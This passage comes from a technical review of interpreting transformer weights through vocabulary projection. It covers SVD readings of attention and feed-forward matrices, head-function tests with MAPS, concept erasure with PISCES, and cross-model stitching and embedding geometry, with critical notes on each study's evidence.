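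| Feed-forward values | 0.0108 | 0.0098 |

Every gap is positive, so the real lists are more coherent than chance on average. But when Belrose and colleagues plotted the scores for the right singular vectors of the OV matrices, most were no better than those from shuffled weights, and a minority of very high scores produced the gap. In preliminary experiments on larger models, both lenses performed poorly.

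According to the appendix, the gap is consistently larger with the tuned lens, but in its results the gap is smaller for the singular vectors of both feed-forward matrices and for feed-forward values. The tuned lens increases the gap most for keys, where it applies a correction suited only to values, so a more coherent list is not necessarily more accurate.

The table also seems to contain an error. Before subtraction, the scores for the real OV and QK matrices are identical to four decimal places, on both sides and with both lenses, even though the matrices are different and their shuffled versions have different scores. Someone probably copied one set of results over the other, so the table cannot show whether QK matrices are readable.

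If the OV scores are the correct ones, they support projecting what a head writes. With the logit lens, the gap for the right singular vectors, which are the writing directions, is ten times the gap for the reading directions. The feed-forward results don't follow this pattern, since keys have a larger gap than values.

These results also count against Millidge and Black's case for replacing neurons with singular vectors. With the logit lens, individual keys and values have gaps about three times as large as the singular vectors of the same matrices. The comparison may be unfair to SVD if the averages include hundreds of low-ranked vectors, because Millidge and Black found that feed-forward singular vectors beyond about the hundredth were usually unreadable. Even so, it does not support the idea that singular vectors are the better unit for feed-forward layers.

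These scores seem to conflict with GPT-3's 70 to 80%. Part of the difference may come from the models, since the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The measures also differ, because GPT-3 made a yes-or-no classification of the top 30 vectors of feed-forward matrices and accepted grammatical themes, which the BPEmb score can miss. But the lack of a baseline for GPT-3 matters most. If GPT-3 would also have found themes in many lists from shuffled weights, both results could be true of the same model. The 70 to 80% is therefore best treated as an upper estimate for GPT-2, and Belrose and colleagues' result as a reason not to assume that it holds for other models.

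### Later work on singular vectors

Much of the later work has also used GPT-2. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used singular directions to break circuits in GPT-2 small into finer parts. Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, applied SVD to feed-forward layers across the GPT-2 family. They treat each part of the decomposition as a "detector-effector unit", in which one vector detects an input pattern and controls how strongly a second vector affects the output. They report that their method finds the most important pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train an auxiliary model, such as a sparse autoencoder.

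Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested a newer model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. They cut each matrix into blocks of columns, or tiles, and decomposed each tile separately. They then added the resulting writing directions to the residual stream and compared the change in the model's output scores with the scores from direct projection. The rank correlation between the two depended heavily on the layer:

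| Layers | Feed-forward output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the early feed-forward layers, then, a word list is almost no help in predicting a vector's total effect on the output. This result agrees with Millidge and Black's finding that early lists are hard to read, and does not depend on anyone's judgment of what counts as a theme. Manvi and Tajreen also report that all 182 matrices passed their tests, but this is weak support for the word lists. The steering test applied only to matrices that write to the residual stream, exempted the first six layers, and required a correlation of only 0.05.

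They also measured how much of a layer's output on Wikipedia text lies along each direction. For the feed-forward output matrix in layer 12, the average share above a random direction was 12.2% for tiled SVD and 1.5% for ordinary SVD. This suggests that the directions a matrix amplifies most are not always the ones it uses most on real text.

But the comparison favors tiles. Perpendicular directions each account for a separate share of the output, so at most eight could average 12.2%. The default settings produce up to 36 tile directions per feed-forward output matrix, and those from different tiles can be nearly identical, so they can account for much of the same output.

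Reading only the top 30 or 50 singular vectors may also miss part of what a model has learned. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with random matrix theory, which predicts the range of singular values for a matrix of random numbers. The singular vectors for values outside that range tended to line up with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs. In some matrices, the values outside the range included the smallest as well as the largest. Removing the small ones made the models worse, especially after fine-tuning.

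Millidge and Black left open whether low-ranked vectors contain little semantic information or whether projection fails to show it. Staats and colleagues make the second explanation more likely for vectors with the very smallest singular values, though they did not test whether those vectors have readable word lists.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, extended SVD readings to GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but decomposed only the output matrix, which turns the last hidden state into token scores. Many of the resulting lists show a clear pattern. One list from GPT-OSS-120B contains software terms, such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". Some of Gemma's lists contain English words in a spelling that printers abandoned around 1800, and several of Qwen's contain Korean characters. These vectors are in the output coordinates by definition, so their lists are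 not evidence that projection works for inner layers.

Miyashita scored each list by the average cosine similarity between its top 20 tokens' vectors in the output matrix. Gemma's list of old spellings scored 0.88, while a readable list of nouns in GPT-OSS-120B, including "Colours", "Ages" and "Batteries", scored only 0.10. The score is partly circular, because tokens that score high on the same direction have similar vectors. It is also hard to compare between models. Gemma's first singular value is 3.8 times its second, which suggests that its token vectors share a large common component that would raise the similarity of any two tokens. Interpreting the scores would require a comparison with randomly chosen tokens from the same model.

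### Reading weights without word lists

Other researchers try to interpret weights without translating them into words. Some build models with bilinear layers, which compute (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each output is then a fixed weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so matrix and tensor decompositions can describe the whole layer, including its nonlinear part. Others study weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports that 17 to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models were interpretable, against 5 to 9% in two ordinary ones. The researchers had a language model describe when a given weight matters, then checked the description on new text. In May 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters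 into simpler components, using the effects of removing them as a guide. The sparse-transformer study and Goodfire's method both require running the model on text, which Dar's method does not.

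## Tests by editing, prediction and transfer between models

A weight's word list can be readable but show little about what the model does. For example, a feed-forward neuron's value vector might produce a list of animal names even if the neuron never fires on real text. A word list also describes its vector only partially. When Millidge and Black turned the top words of a singular vector back into a vector, the result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original, so the words captured about a quarter of its squared length. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier researchers for the stricter standard that an interpretation should predict what happens when someone changes the model's weights or activations.

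### Deleting one direction from a head

Millidge and Black ran a test of this kind on an OV matrix in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium. SVD writes the matrix M as a sum of parts s·abᵀ, so deleting the i-th part takes one subtraction and no training:

M̂ = M − sᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ.

For a hidden state x, the head's output changes from xM to xM − sᵢ(x·aᵢ)bᵢᵀ. The output no longer has a component along bᵢ, and its components along the other singular vectors stay the same.

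They deleted the vector whose list contained words about fire, then gave the model a prompt that strongly cues the word "fire". The log-probability of "fire" fell much further than when they deleted other vectors from the head, and it rose when they deleted a vector associated with ice.

Much of this effect follows from arithmetic. "Fire" tops the list because its embedding has a large inner product with b, and only one more layer follows layer 22, so removing b lowers the word's score almost directly. Beyond the arithmetic, the test provides evidence from a single prompt that the head writes along this direction when "fire" fits the context.

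The edit rarely changed the model's overall behavior. Millidge and Black concluded that the processing is spread across many modules, and that a useful edit would have to change several at once. A commenter suggested a broader test, deleting every unreadable vector and then every readable one, but Millidge and Black did not report running it in their post.

### Switching off toxic values

Belrose and colleagues edited several feed-forward values at once. Geva and others had earlier made GPT-2 medium less toxic by permanently activating values whose word lists an automatic rater scored as harmless. Belrose and colleagues found that most such lists contain neutral words like "the" and "and", which do nothing to counteract toxicity. They instead found the values with the most toxic lists and set their activations to zero. In OPT-125M, the unedited model had a toxicity score of 0.50 on prompts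 that tend to provoke toxic text:

| Values switched off | Chosen by plain projection | Chosen by tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Turning off 20 values hardly changed the model's general ability to predict text. Its perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, rose from 27.66 to 27.73.

The same edit had no significant effect on Pythia 125M, Pythia 350M, GPT-Neo 125M or GPT-2 medium. The quality of the logit lens would suggest the opposite pattern, since the lens works well on GPT-2 and fails on OPT-125M. These results don't show whether the lists are right. Twenty values are a tiny fraction of any of these models, so the edit could fail even if the lists were right, and Belrose and colleagues report no comparison of the one success with switching off 20 random values.

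### Erasing a whole concept

More recently, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) used projection to remove a concept from a model's weights, with a method called PISCES, described in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. They chose not to edit individual values directly because they thought a value may contribute to several concepts, and a concept may be spread across many values. Instead, they used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a vector as a combination of many simpler features.

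To erase a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, for example, PISCES multiplies every feature's vector by the unembedding matrix to get a list of words for each feature, then selects the features whose lists are dominated by Harry Potter terms. A person checks these candidates. The method then finds the feed-forward values that contain the features most strongly, gives the features negative weights, and rebuilds the values.

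Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on 11 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with four other methods, including RMU and ELM, which rely on fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. The last column gives accuracy on the erased concept after the model was trained further on text about it, with the answers to the test questions filtered out.

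| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU are about equal before retraining, but retraining brings back clearly less of the knowledge that PISCES removed. On Gemma, a fourth method, MEMIT, resisted retraining about as well (52.1) but badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

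The result most relevant to Dar's method is that, in Gemma, erasure worked better for concepts whose features had word lists that closely matched the concept. Across the 11 concepts, the correlation between this match and the accuracy remaining after erasure was −0.72. Erasure went well for baseball and golf, which had clear features, and worse for uranium, which did not. However, the lists describe the features of an autoencoder, which must be trained on text, rather than the model's own weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also say that projection is less reliable in early layers.

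### Predicting what attention heads do

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed Dar's reading of OV matrices into a method for testing every head in a model. The new method, MAPS, starts from nearly the same table of word pairs:

M = Eᵀ·W_OV·U.

Here E is the input embedding matrix and U is the unembedding matrix, so the method can handle models that keep the two separate. The entry for "France" and "Paris" measures how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France".

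Heads above the first layer don't receive raw embeddings, so Elhelo and Geva's MAPS first passes each embedding through the model's first feed-forward module. They used this step for every model except Llama-3.1 70B, where skipping it gave better results. The step partly addresses the problem of interpreting weights that respond to hidden states deep in the model.

Instead of looking for themes in the largest entries, MAPS starts with a relation, such as country to capital, and a set D of word pairs that express it. A head's score is the share of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the k highest entries in the row for s:

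φ(M) = (1/|D|) Σ 1[t is in the top k of row s].

For most relations k is 10 (25 in Llama, which has a larger vocabulary). A head counts as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%. Reversing the signs in M finds heads that suppress the second word instead.

Elhelo and Geva applied the method to 20 relations and six models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. As a control, which Millidge and Black had not run for their labels, they replaced the heads with random matrices of similar scale. In GPT-2 xl, 250 of the 1,200 heads implemented at least one relation, compared with five of the random matrices. In the other five models, no random matrix did.

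They then compared the scores with the heads' behavior on text. They gave a model prompts such as "This is a document about England", multiplied each head's output by U, and checked whether "London" was among the top words. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between this score and the static one was 0.85 for capitals and 0.95 for copying names. It was lower for some other relations, at 0.45 for matching occupations to workplaces and 0.36 for giving a word's last letter. The comparison tests whether an embedding can stand in for the hidden state that a head receives, and for most relations it can. It does not test the output side of the table, because both scores use U.

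The causal test was to remove heads. Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero, up to 150 of them in most models, and measured accuracy on questions that require the relation. They compared this with removing as many random heads, and with the effect on questions about other relations. Some of the results for Pythia 12B were:

| Relation | All heads intact | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other relations, before and after |
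|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

This test is much stronger evidence than the "fire" edit because MAPS selected the heads from the weights alone, and removing them destroyed one ability while leaving others mostly intact. The effect was often smaller in the Llama models, but it still exceeded both comparisons for nine of 11 relations. Because the test removes many heads together, it is better evidence for the ranking as a whole than for the interpretation of any single head.

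MAPS also found all the heads that earlier studies of GPT-2 small and medium had identified as copying names or supplying capital cities. The predictions usually held for names that the model splits into several tokens, even though the tables contain only single tokens.

### A correction to Dar's lists of top pairs

Dar and colleagues listed the largest entries in the whole table to describe a head without choosing a relation in advance. Elhelo and Geva point out that tokens with long embedding vectors get large entries whatever the head does. They also point out that the top entries may all come from a few rows, so the list may describe the head's effect on only a few words.

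They instead rank tokens by how much the head amplifies them, ‖eW_OV‖ / ‖e‖, where e is the token's embedding. They take the top 30 and list the five words that each promotes most. In GPT-2 xl, the resulting pairs have an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.01 with the pairs that Dar's procedure selects. Dar's pairs are real entries in the table, but they may summarize a head poorly.

GPT-4o found a pattern in the new lists for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60 to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20 to 60% in the early and last layers. One head maps day to month, month to year and year to decade. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether a pattern was present.

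MAPS does not cover QK matrices, and it cannot express operations that depend on position or on a phrase. Elhelo and Geva suggest that MAPS finds fewer operations in early layers because the model may not yet use the output vocabulary there. They also cite *Backward Lens* (2024), in which Katz and colleagues extend vocabulary projection from a model's weights to its gradients, the signals that training uses to change the weights.

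### Singular vectors within circuits

*Beyond Components*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, comes closer to the test that Millidge and Black's commenter proposed. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi wanted to know how many singular vectors GPT-2 small needs for a given task. They gave each vector a mask m between 0 and 1. At m = 1 the vector processes the real input, and at m = 0 it processes the input from an altered prompt with a different answer. In QK matrices, they simply removed the masked part. Training then minimized

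KL( original prediction ‖ masked prediction ) + λ Σ m,

which preserves the model's predictions while keeping as few vectors as possible.

In the task of identifying which of two people receives an object, about 9% of the vectors were enough for an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. In choosing "he" or "she", about 3% gave 0.75, compared with 0.77. Results were weaker on the third task, continuing a range of years with a later year, where about 5% of the vectors gave an exact-match score of only 0.33.

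The learned selection reproduced the model's predictions much better than the vectors with the largest singular values did. This fits Manvi and Tajreen's evidence that the top-ranked vectors are not always the most used.

Ahmad and colleagues used scores on example prompts, rather than word lists, to identify the roles of three singular vectors in one attention head's QK matrix. One separates names from verbs such as "went" and "gave", another responds to names in general, and the third picks out the first token of the text. QK vectors can therefore have clear functions even though projecting them rarely produces readable word lists.

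They did use projection for OV matrices, where some vectors' lists contain masculine or feminine words. They replaced these vectors' activations with the average activations for the opposite gender and multiplied the vectors' singular values. At high multiples, the model almost always switched pronouns. One of their tables uses a factor of 20, so the experiment shows that the vectors can control the pronoun, but not that they determine it at their normal strength.

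### Matching the layers of two models

Dar and colleagues reasoned that if transformers operate in embedding space, models with the same vocabulary should share that space, because it "depends only on the tokenizer". They ran two experiments on this idea, which can't be tested within a single model.

The first test used MultiBERTs, 25 copies of the language model BERT that differ only in the random seed used for training. Dar and colleagues took two copies, A and B, and multiplied the weight vectors of each by its own embedding matrix. They computed the correlation between every vector in A and every vector in B, then averaged the absolute values for each pair of layers. Finally, they used an algorithm to pair each layer of A with one layer of B to maximize the total similarity.

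For every type of weight, each layer tended to match the same-numbered layer in the other copy. Without projection, the pairing looked random. The result also held for other pairs of seeds, despite BERT's nonlinear output step, which violates one of the method's formal requirements.

The contrast is real, but it doesn't require the models to compute with words. Suppose B is a copy of A with every hidden state rotated by a matrix Q. A value v becomes vQ, and the embedding matrix becomes QᵀE. The raw vectors v and vQ look unrelated, yet

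(vQ)(QᵀE) = vE,

so their projections are identical. The embeddings act as shared landmarks that cancel the arbitrary choice of coordinates. The experiment shows that the two models place their weights similarly relative to those landmarks. It leaves open whether the top words explain what a weight does, since the correlations use the whole vocabulary.

### Stitching one model onto another

The second experiment passed hidden states between models, a technique called stitching. Dar and colleagues took the GPT-2 base model that they had fine-tuned to classify movie reviews and kept only its last three layers. They fed these layers with hidden states from GPT-2 medium, which had no such training. The two models have hidden states of different sizes, so a matrix has to convert one into the other:

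K = E_A·E_B⁺,

where A is GPT-2 medium, B is GPT-2 base and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. The first factor turns a hidden state of A into scores for all the words, and the second finds the hidden state of B that best reproduces those scores. Nobody has to read the scores here, so there was no reason to use the transpose.

In three of 11 runs, the combined model classified about 70% of reviews correctly when the hidden states came from the top layers of GPT-2 medium. The other eight runs did no better than chance (50%). K was presumably the same in every run, because fine-tuning changed only the top three layers and the classifier. If so, whether a run succeeded depended on how those layers happened to learn the task. Three successes are hard to explain if K carries no information about sentiment, but the method is unreliable. By comparison, Belrose and colleagues cite studies in which a trained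 map joined separately trained networks with minimal loss of performance.

### One space or similar geometry?

Any two models with the same vocabulary share a space with one coordinate per word by definition. Dar's claim has content only if equivalent vectors get similar scores in it, which depends on whether the models arrange their embeddings alike. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, measured this. For each model, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair among 20,000 tokens, then correlated the results across models with the same tokenizer:

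| Models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 1B and 8B, output matrices | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 1B and 8B, input matrices | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 27B | 0.39 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B and OLMo-7B | 0.32 |

A shared tokenizer is clearly not enough to make two models' embeddings similar. GPT-NeoX-20B and OLMo-7B share one but were trained on different text, and Lee and colleagues suggest that training data plays a large role. Llama 3 8B has separate input and output matrices, and only its output matrix resembles that of the smaller model, which uses one matrix for both. Dar's stitching experiment used two models whose embeddings are unusually similar.

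Lee and colleagues also transferred steering vectors, which push a model toward some behavior when added to its hidden states. They used least squares to fit a linear map from one model's output embeddings to the other's, then applied it to the steering vector. Vectors from Llama 3 1B and 3B usually shifted the 8B model's answers on traits such as sycophancy and refusal much as its own vectors did. In GPT-2, transferred vectors usually reduced toxicity about as well as the model's own. Many of the Llama vectors acted on layers 10 to 15, so a map fitted only to the output embeddings works to some extent in the middle of the model. But some effects were small, and the chosen layers differ between behaviors.

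If Lee and colleagues' procedure used every token, its map from model B to model A would be the transpose of Dar's K from A to B. Both maps are computed from the two models' embedding matrices alone. Projecting through the vocabulary is therefore a way of fitting a linear map between the models, and it should work only as well as their embeddings correspond. The evidence supports similar geometry, up to a linear map, among models trained on similar data, but not a universal space determined by the tokenizer alone.
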